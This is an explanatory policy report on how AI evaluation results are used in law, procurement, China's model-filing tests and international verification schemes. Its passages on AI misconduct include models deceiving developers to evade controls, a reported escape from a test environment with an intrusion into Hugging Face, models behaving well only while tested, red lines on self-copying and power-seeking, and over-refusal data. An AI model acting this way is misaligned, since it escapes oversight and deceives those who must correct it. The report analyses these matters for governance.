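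The bill also requires the verifier to issue a fresh report within seven days if new information or new abilities undermine an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check whether a finding can be reproduced, and must define which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new disclosure.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, counts as such an incident unless it happens during an evaluation designed to bring out the deception. Developers therefore don't have to report a worrying result from such an evaluation within 72 hours, though it should still appear in the published risk assessment. The exclusion avoids penalising developers for looking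 for bad behaviour.

The bill's power to stop a model depends on "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A verifier who finds that such a risk is imminent must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

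The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order can be partial, for example by allowing use only with specified safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. A final order needs a written finding, lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

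Test results can support an order, but the bill doesn't always require them. If the Secretary has published assessment methods relevant to the finding, officials must apply them and include the results in the written statement. If there are none, that clause requires no technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who would have more expertise in AI security, but can act without the Under Secretary's agreement.

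In December 2026, the bill had not become law, and it was unclear whether its authors were still working together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

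That last change addresses one of the main objections to the original bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules, so the original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the bill was aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

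Congress had already debated whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, would have blocked states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to ArcaMax. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the state laws it would override.

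### Other federal proposals

Senators from both parties have negotiated over a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on people close to the talks. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text, so it was unclear what "unsafe" would mean or whether the government would need a test result to block a model.

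*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By 29 September the talks had stopped, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, has since said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

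Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and have registered evaluators assess them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, much as under the FRONTIER Act. But Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. According to Reuters, summarising a Politico report of 16 October, the draft would also forbid any other federal body from halting a model's development or use.

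The draft goes further than Anthropic's earlier public position. When the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was under discussion, Biometric Update reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because if its draft had been law in June, the government would probably have needed a judge's approval before suspending the company's models.

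The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the department's evaluation programme and hand over material on request, including the model's code and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Participating would be enough to comply, because the bill sets no result that a model has to achieve. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system to Congress, which could then add a pass mark.

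Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act also focuses on access. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or pay at least $100,000 a day while it remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Warner has presented the bill as mandatory government testing (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). In three weeks, the agency could run many automated tests, but probably not a careful trial of how much the model helps human attackers.

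Some Democrats want to require developers to meet safety standards before releasing a model. Under a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the standards agency NIST would write the standards and independent auditors would check compliance before release. The standards would amount to a pass mark whose strictness depended on what NIST wrote. The framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, is a policy outline from October 2026, and a bill would still have to define the tests.

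The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require federal approval before the release of any advanced model and permanently ban systems that exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists other criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Regulators would need tests to apply these criteria.

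The table sets the laws and the main federal proposals side by side.

| Law or proposal | Who tests | What a bad result can lead to | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer; Commission if it chooses | Duty to reduce the risk; restriction or withdrawal | Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Disclosure; steps promised in the developer's framework | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
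| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Disclosure; steps promised in the developer's framework | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer; licensed verifier for the largest | Disclosure; recommended corrections; temporary suspension | Secretary of Commerce, with court review | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for breaking an order |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | Blocked release | Government, with court challenge | Not public |
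| Anthropic's draft | Developer; registered evaluator | Suspension | Federal judge | Not public |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (bill) | Department of Energy | No fixed consequence | Congress, in later legislation | At least $1 million a day for not taking part |
| Sanders-Casar (bill) | Regulators, with full access | Refusal of approval; permanent ban | Federal government | Up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban |

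None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass lapses when the new one meets in January 2027 and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they had not agreed on a common bill, and Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, could veto any bill they pass.

### Should the government be able to block a release?

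Supporters of a power to block releases argue that disclosure doesn't help if a developer publishes an alarming result and releases the model anyway. The developer gains revenue and a lead over competitors, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Fines can discourage this, but a fine imposed after a large attack comes too late for the victims. Nor can a fine undo the release of a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

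This case grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. This supports having outsiders examine the models. It is weaker support for letting officials block them, since those officials would have to rely on the same imperfect understanding.

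Opponents doubt that officials can use the power well. Rules may fall behind the technology, and a mistaken order would deprive users of a harmless model and cost its developer a lot of money. The government may also have political reasons to favour one company or punish another. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to a cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Trump and his allies add that restrictions could weaken the United States in competition with other countries, especially China.

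Complaints about the federal government's conduct in 2026 can be used to argue for or against giving it a formal power to restrict models. An administration that has already forced a company to suspend its models, without a public standard for such decisions, may be too unpredictable to trust with that power. But the suspension shows that the government can stop a model without a dedicated statute. A law could restrain it by requiring written reasons, a time limit and court review. The FRONTIER Act does this, and it would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. People who oppose it because they distrust the government have to explain why the current arrangement is safer.

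The harder problem is that test results alone can't show that a catastrophe is "present or impending", as the Secretary would have to. A capability evaluation may show that a model can attack a well-defended network, but not that anyone is about to use it that way, that the target's defences will fail or that the damage will exceed $1 billion. The Secretary would also need evidence such as signs that attackers already have access or that the developer has lost control of the model. The EU's standard is easier to meet with tests, because a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk need not be about something imminent.

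The burden of proof widens this gap because, as the previous section showed, a regulator that has to prove a model is over the threshold will miss many models that are. The FRONTIER Act sets no statistical standard of proof, but it puts the burden of justification on the Secretary. The Secretary would therefore probably issue orders only where the evidence was overwhelming or an incident had already occurred. This protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it also leaves many dangerous, uncertain cases to their own judgement.

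A requirement for approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the Sanders-Casar bill or Cantwell's framework, a developer whose test results were inconclusive might have to wait, even if its model was harmless. Whether this delay is justified depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and how often the tests would wrongly hold up a safe model. Nobody has good estimates of either, which makes a temporary order attractive. A wrong decision expires after 45 or 90 days, and testers can use the time to gather better evidence. For that to work, officials need access to the model and a testing plan ready before the order begins, because 45 days is short for anything more demanding than automated tests.

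## Pass marks for market entry, public contracts and funding

Unlike the bills in Congress, China's rules already set numerical pass marks that a model must reach before the public can use it. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator in mainland China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The pass marks are part of a safety assessment included in the filing. By 30 June 2026, 988 generative AI services had completed this process, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, which cites the regulator's count. Another 598 products had completed a separate registration for applications that directly use a model already on file.

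### China's three tests

The pass marks come from two standards. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024 for providers preparing to file. The standard that replaced it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect in November 2025 with the same figures.

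| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Permitted questions | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider assembles the question banks itself and should update them at least once a month. The first bank must cover 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, age discrimination, copyright infringement and leaks of personal information. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the answers, then repeats the check with software that looks for keywords or classifies the text.

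The forbidden questions cover the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination. The model must refuse at least 285 of them in a sample of 300. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 15 of these out of 300.

A model that refused everything would pass the forbidden-question test, and probably the first test too because a refusal contains almost none of the listed risks, but it would fail on the permitted questions. Censorship aside, setting both a minimum and a maximum refusal rate is sensible, because a useless model could pass a test that counted only refusals. However, the standards make an exception for specialised services. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, can leave Chinese history out of the permitted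 questions if it includes the subject in the forbidden ones, so the chatbot can pass by refusing to discuss history at all.

The pass marks are also less rigid than they appear. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% figure is in the main text. The refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text only instructs providers to refuse obviously extreme questions or obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and to answer everything else. Under the 2024 text, a provider that missed a requirement could say so in its report and explain how it planned to comply. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated both standards, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

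Providers can run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. The 2024 text requires at least three responsible people to sign an in-house report, but it does not limit how often a provider may draw a new sample. A provider could therefore report only its best run, as in the earlier cyber example. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% on forbidden questions would pass a single run about 10% of the time, but it would pass at least one of five runs with fresh questions about 40% of the time.

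Some of the companies that take the tests also helped design them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafters of the 2025 standard, along with universities and government bodies.

The tests leave out most of the dangers that Western safety rules focus on. The 2024 text tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons. But none of these dangers is named among the 31 risks, so a model can reach every pass mark without being tested for them.

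### Preparing for the regulator

The CAC tests models itself as well as relying on the provider's report. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes several rounds of direct testing by the authorities, in contrast to China's older registration scheme for algorithms, which was largely a formality. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI had been required to take part. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

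Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a newspaper interview with an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou. A team from the Cyberspace Administration of China carried out the review in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed, could not tell exactly why, and asked its peers for advice. It passed on the second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", and the process took months.

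Keeping the regulator's questions and reasons secret makes it harder for companies to memorise the right answers. It also gives a company that has failed an incentive to make its model more cautious than the written standard requires. The second effect is a plausible inference, but one employee's story can't show how often it happens.

The Wall Street Journal reported in the same month that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to the passage in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the process and are at least ten times the minimums in the standard.

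This work has created a market for outside help. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) relays a later Wall Street Journal report on specialised agencies that prepare AI companies for the test. The 9to5Mac headline misstates the rule. A model may answer the 2,000 questions as long as its answers are acceptable, and the 95% refusal rate applies to a separate bank of forbidden questions.

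The Standardization Administration of China suggests that providers prepare by building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. The sections on training and testing don't tell providers to keep training questions separate from test questions, so a high score may only reflect familiarity with the questions.

### Refusals and behaviour after approval

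*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what Chinese models refuse by giving ten models from China and elsewhere the same requests with one detail changed. In one experiment, the requests set a political activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China.

In another experiment, the researchers varied whether a request involved organising people and whether it supported the government. Organising mattered more, and the Chinese models often refused to help with it even when the activity was peaceful and pro-government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that the authorities suppress calls to collective action more heavily than criticism.

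The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could distinguish it from criticism that did. Liu and colleagues suggest that because companies risk punishment for leaving prohibited content available, refusing too much may cost them less than identifying that content precisely. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and foreign models also differ in their training data and design. The filing rules would fit the explanation, since the 5% limit covers only questions that the provider has chosen as permitted.

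Other studies suggest that over-refusal is uncommon in ordinary use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer purely financial questions, or 0.08%. Models from other countries refused none. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Mentions of protests in Hong Kong also caused refusals, even in reports from non-Chinese companies.

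On a broader range of social issues, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. An overall refusal rate would not have shown that DeepSeek's refusals stood out for their subjects, such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

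Models sometimes refuse to answer questions for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that its count of refusals included cases in which a model said it didn't know who the politician was. Some Chinese models refused more often when the figure was Chinese, but Wenxiaoyan, a popular Chinese chatbot, showed no such clear pattern.

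A high score on compliance with China's rules doesn't necessarily indicate political censorship. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) reports compliance rates for five Chinese and five foreign models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored highest at 98.3%, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, scored 73.2%. One likely reason is that China's rules also cover discrimination, violence and pornography, which foreign developers train their models to avoid too.

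Chinese services continue to follow the official line on the most sensitive subjects after approval. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie with questions in simplified Chinese. They gave the government's authorised wording on the legitimacy of one-party rule and the current leaders.

An update can also make a model stricter. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes the China Media Project on two versions of DeepSeek's R1, released about four months apart. The first version's output listed China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail, while the second's was less detailed and more firmly in favor of China's position. The change could be due to regulation or to the company's own caution.

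Evidence is mixed on whether these restrictions withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to circumvent. In one experiment in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance*, however, researchers told each model to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse, and the Chinese models still refused 90.6% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the foreign ones. The filing standard's basic refusal test samples questions from a prepared bank, so it can't show how a model will respond to users who keep rewording their requests.

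### Political neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has used its purchasing power for a different political aim. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, chiefly diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

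The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on the order in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies have to obtain from the vendor an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the methods and results of any tests for political bias. Neutrality is a condition of sale, but the guidance doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so agencies have to judge for themselves whether a vendor has met that condition.

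One way to measure a model's neutrality is to give it matched requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against stricter gun laws, and compare the answers. Suppose a vendor tests 200 pairs. The model treats both sides alike in 180 of them, refuses only the left-wing request in 6, and refuses only the right-wing request in 14. This is weak evidence of bias against the right. If each of the 20 uneven pairs were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The vendor would need many more pairs to show convincingly whether the model was neutral.

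Larger samples would not settle the disagreement over what to measure. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides equally, so the test also has to score the quality of the answers. The people or models that score them may be politically biased themselves. Someone also has to choose the topics and decide which requests are true opposites.

The order's two principles can also conflict. When the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, an accurate answer will look one-sided in a test that rewards equal treatment. Critics say the order is itself partisan because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. Its supporters reply that some developers had built political preferences into their models, and that taxpayers should not have to pay for those models. The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, but a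 test that shows a model's answers lean one way can't establish whether the developer intended it.

### Contracts that prevent testing

A buyer that can't test a product has to rely on the seller's scores. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform from a start-up under a contract that barred any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, and the clause may have been standard wording included without much thought. The case shows how easily even a buyer with legal expertise could have given up the right to check what it was buying, though it doesn't show how common such clauses are.

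Federal agencies have more protection. In two memoranda from April 2025, M-25-21 and M-25-22, OMB told them to keep measuring how their AI systems perform and to make sure their contracts allow it. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test a system in realistic conditions before deployment, write an assessment of its likely effects, and have an independent reviewer within the agency check that assessment. Ho and colleagues conclude that a contract forbidding tests of such a system would conflict with these rules.

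Testing of this kind gives an agency better evidence than a general benchmark. For example, a model's bar exam score only weakly predicts how well the model will help an agency's lawyers with their own cases. Trying several models on a sample of those cases measures something much closer to what the agency is paying for, and gives a vendor less opportunity to train its model on the questions.

The two main obstacles to better public evaluation, according to Ho and colleagues, are funding and independence. An official who has championed a new system may not want to find out that it performs badly. The memorandum that M-25-22 replaced would have shifted some of the burden to vendors by having agencies write testing duties, including red-teaming, into contracts and require vendors to hand over the results. That arrangement saves the agency money but leaves it more dependent on the vendor.

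### Government tests of foreign models

The US State and Commerce Departments have also tested Chinese models for political content. They asked the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and scored how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions, according to a government memo described in Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025).

These tests and China's filing test can reward opposite answers to the same question. A model that repeats Beijing's view of a territorial dispute is more likely to pass the Chinese test but scores worse on the American one. A developer that wants to sell in both countries has good reason to offer two versions, or to filter only its Chinese service.

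In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a wider comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It rated DeepSeek's models worse on performance, security and their tendency to repeat Chinese government narratives. The Commerce Secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The comparison had no legal force and set no score below which agencies had to reject a model, but it could still give cautious buyers a reason to choose an American product.

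Publishing such results helps buyers who can't run their own tests. But the US government also wants American companies to win customers from Chinese ones, so outsiders need to be able to check its methods, including how the testers accessed the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* warns that an intermediary can silently hide the developer's content filter. A company that plans to run DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers could learn little from a test of DeepSeek's online service.

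Running the weights elsewhere may not remove every restriction, though. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models were more likely to refuse a request when it concerned China. They point out that a restriction trained into the weights remains wherever the model is run. China's rules could therefore affect the answers users get in other countries, even though the CAC has no authority there.

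### Money, computing power and access

Investors probably pay attention to benchmark scores too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes capital flowing towards high scorers and builds this into a simulation as an assumption. The effect of a score is hard to separate from that of other things investors can see, because a company whose model tops the rankings often also has growing sales and a well-known research team. Better evidence might come from cases where a benchmark's publisher corrected a mistake, changing a company's score while its product stayed the same.

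China's filing standards and the US purchasing memoranda don't allocate public computing power or research grants by test score. A government that did so would be ranking developers, and small differences in score could have large consequences. Suppose two laboratories compete for a year's use of a public supercomputer. Their models would answer 71% and 70% of the questions in a large collection correctly, but each is tested on a separate random sample of 400. The weaker model would score higher more than a third of the time.

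An unlucky result could also have lasting effects, because the winner could use the supercomputer to train a better model and improve its chances in the next round. A funding body could limit the role of luck by setting a minimum score and choosing among the laboratories above it on other grounds, such as the value of the research they propose. This would also weaken the incentive to train for the test, since points above the minimum would bring no reward.

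Test results already affect access to models in China. Under the TC260 text of 2024, a company that builds a public service on someone else's foundation model must use one that its developer has filed with the authorities. A developer that fails the filing test therefore loses business customers as well as public users, and those businesses have fewer models to choose from. Foreign companies face a further restriction. According to 9to5Mac, the government has effectively forced Apple to use a Chinese company's model for its AI features in China, and Apple has made a deal with Alibaba.

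## Test results as conditions in international agreements

A government controls the test when it evaluates a model before buying it or allowing it on the market. Under an international agreement, it would have to rely on a test of a model that a rival owns and wants to keep secret. No treaty in force makes AI development conditional on a test score, but several proposals would. In autumn 2026, the United States and China began talks that may cover how they test their models.

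### Pauses, red lines and certified countries

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2024, would commit its signatories, including at least the United States and China, to halt potentially unsafe training on their territory if AI came too close to escaping human control. The signatories' public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached, because they know how to test models and are independent of the developers. The proposal leaves the choice of tests and scores to the institutes. It doesn't specify what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree about whether there is a danger, or when training may resume.

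Several governments, and research groups in China, are already working on tests for dangerous capabilities. PauseAI argues that if they used the same benchmarks and shared some red lines, it would be an important step towards a treaty. Its examples of benchmarks are RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself, and RE-Bench, which tests skill in AI research. The group also wants a pause to cover unreleased models, because a model could copy or improve itself inside the laboratory. Outside testers would then need access to a company's most closely guarded systems.

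A red line is a kind of ceiling that specifies something no AI system may do, or be able to do. One influential list of five red lines appears in the March 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should act to increase its own power unduly. The fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other four.

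These lines call for different tests. Testers can check for self-copying with a capability evaluation. For power-seeking they have to measure propensity, and a model may behave well only during the test. The line on deception is the hardest to police, because a model that can deceive its testers could produce reassuring results on the other lines. The statement also doesn't specify how large an increase in ability counts as substantial. A later statement, from Venice in September 2024, proposes that states register models, agree on tripwires in advance, and require developers to present a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before deploying a model above a capability threshold. It again leaves governments to set the thresholds.

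The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, urges governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and uncontrolled self-copying, but governments would choose the lines, the testers and the penalties. A government could therefore endorse the call without accepting any particular test. Testing a model also could not show whether some of these lines had been crossed. For example, only an inspection of an army could establish whether it had given an AI system control of nuclear weapons, because that depends on how the army uses the system.

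*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states whose regulation of civilian AI met international standards, rather than certifying each company or model. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. One precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee air safety and doesn't inspect every aircraft itself.

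Model scores would matter only indirectly under this scheme. An auditor might check whether a state requires competent tests and acts on the results, so the state wouldn't have to hand its models to foreigners. But a country could have excellent rules and still use testers who never fail anyone. The new organisation would still have to write the detailed standards. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a military laboratory could build the same model outside it. The trade penalty is also weakest against the countries that matter most, because cutting off the United States or China would hurt every country that did it more than cutting off a small economy would.

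### What a state must verify

Each of these designs depends on states believing one another's results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments, such as the United States and China, could check each other's compliance, on the assumption that a well-resourced state may be trying to cheat. The checking state needs to know that the tester used the right model, ran the test competently and reported the result truthfully.

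Inspectors can identify a model partly by identifying the file that contains its weights. A cryptographic hash converts the weights into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different string. Inspectors can record the string during the test and later compare it with the string from the model in use. Someone still has to verify that the later string comes from the model that is actually running. Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps sensitive data hidden from them. Nvidia's AI chips already offer a version of this. One state could load its test questions into the protected area and the other could load its model's weights, and only the score and the hash would come out.

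The same arrangement helps with truthful reporting, because the chip can sign the score digitally so that any later change is detectable. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and the state under inspection would often have the chips in its own building.

Even with a protected chip, a test can be poor. For example, a model tested with few tools and little computing power can get a score that is authentic but too low. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is so immature that states may remain unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even if engineers solve the security problems.

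A state could also test one model honestly while hiding a stronger one in another data centre. The other side would therefore have to track the chips that could train a hidden model. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or the chips could prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. The location check fails if the owner extracts a chip's private key and uses it to fake the location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread a large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

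Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. The owner could keep a register of jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them in a data centre that both sides trusted. Engineers could also restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, so that each group could run a model to answer users' questions but couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run. These methods come mainly from proposals to cap training computation, but a treaty based on test scores needs something similar, since inspectors can't test a model they don't know about.

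Some checks require no new technology, since employees can report violations and inspectors can interview them. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access to data centres can often substitute for devices that do not exist yet, so much verification may be possible soon if governments want it enough. Most of the methods they describe would still take years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), are also cautiously hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. At the time, many of the technologies did not exist or had not been seriously tested against attack.

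Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of using an AI system as an inspector. If both states trusted the system, it could evaluate a model and report only its verdict, which would protect the model owner's secrets. Each state would first have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

### A pause that depends on automated research

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that each will stop training more powerful models once any model on its territory completes 60 of 100 AI research tasks. The tasks include finding out why a training run failed and making a small model learn faster. State A's best model would complete 70 with good elicitation. The developer hasn't released the model and uses it only to speed up its own research.

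For State B to verify a model's score, State A must first reveal that the model exists, then let B confirm its identity and disclose the tools, computing budget and number of attempts behind the score. The score itself is valuable intelligence, because B can use it to judge how far ahead A is. A realistic test of AI research resembles the work of a leading laboratory, so a state that proposes good tasks also shows its rival some of what its own researchers know. The two states could ask a third country to write the test, but many of the people qualified to write it work for the developers.

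If State A truthfully reported a score of 70, it would lose the research its model could have done, while State B, whose best model completes 50 tasks, could carry on. A therefore gains by reporting a score below 60, and B will have the same incentive once its model improves. Each knows the other has this incentive, so B's honest score of 50 may look as suspicious as a false one. Even a short period of secret progress could matter between close rivals. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

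The treaty could instead make both states stop when either reaches a score of 60. A would then have less to fear from an honest report, because B couldn't catch up during the pause. But if B feared that A was pulling further ahead, it would have a reason to exaggerate, because claiming a 60 would stop both programmes.

Under the original rule, whether A lies should depend on how likely it is to be caught. Let G be the benefit of continuing in secret, L the loss if B discovers the lie, and q the probability of discovery. Lying pays on average if

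(1 − q)G > qL, which is the same as q < G/(G + L).

If discovery would cost three times what A hopes to gain, lying pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%.

A crude lie would be very risky. Suppose State A runs the test properly but records 15 of the 70 successes as failures, lowering the score to 55. Inspectors from State B choose 10 of the 45 reported failures at random and rerun them. The chance of picking at least one altered result is 1 − C(30, 10)/C(45, 10), or about 99%. If the model reliably solves the tasks it solved before, the reruns are likely to produce at least one unexpected success. One wouldn't prove fraud, since models sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck, but several would be hard to explain.

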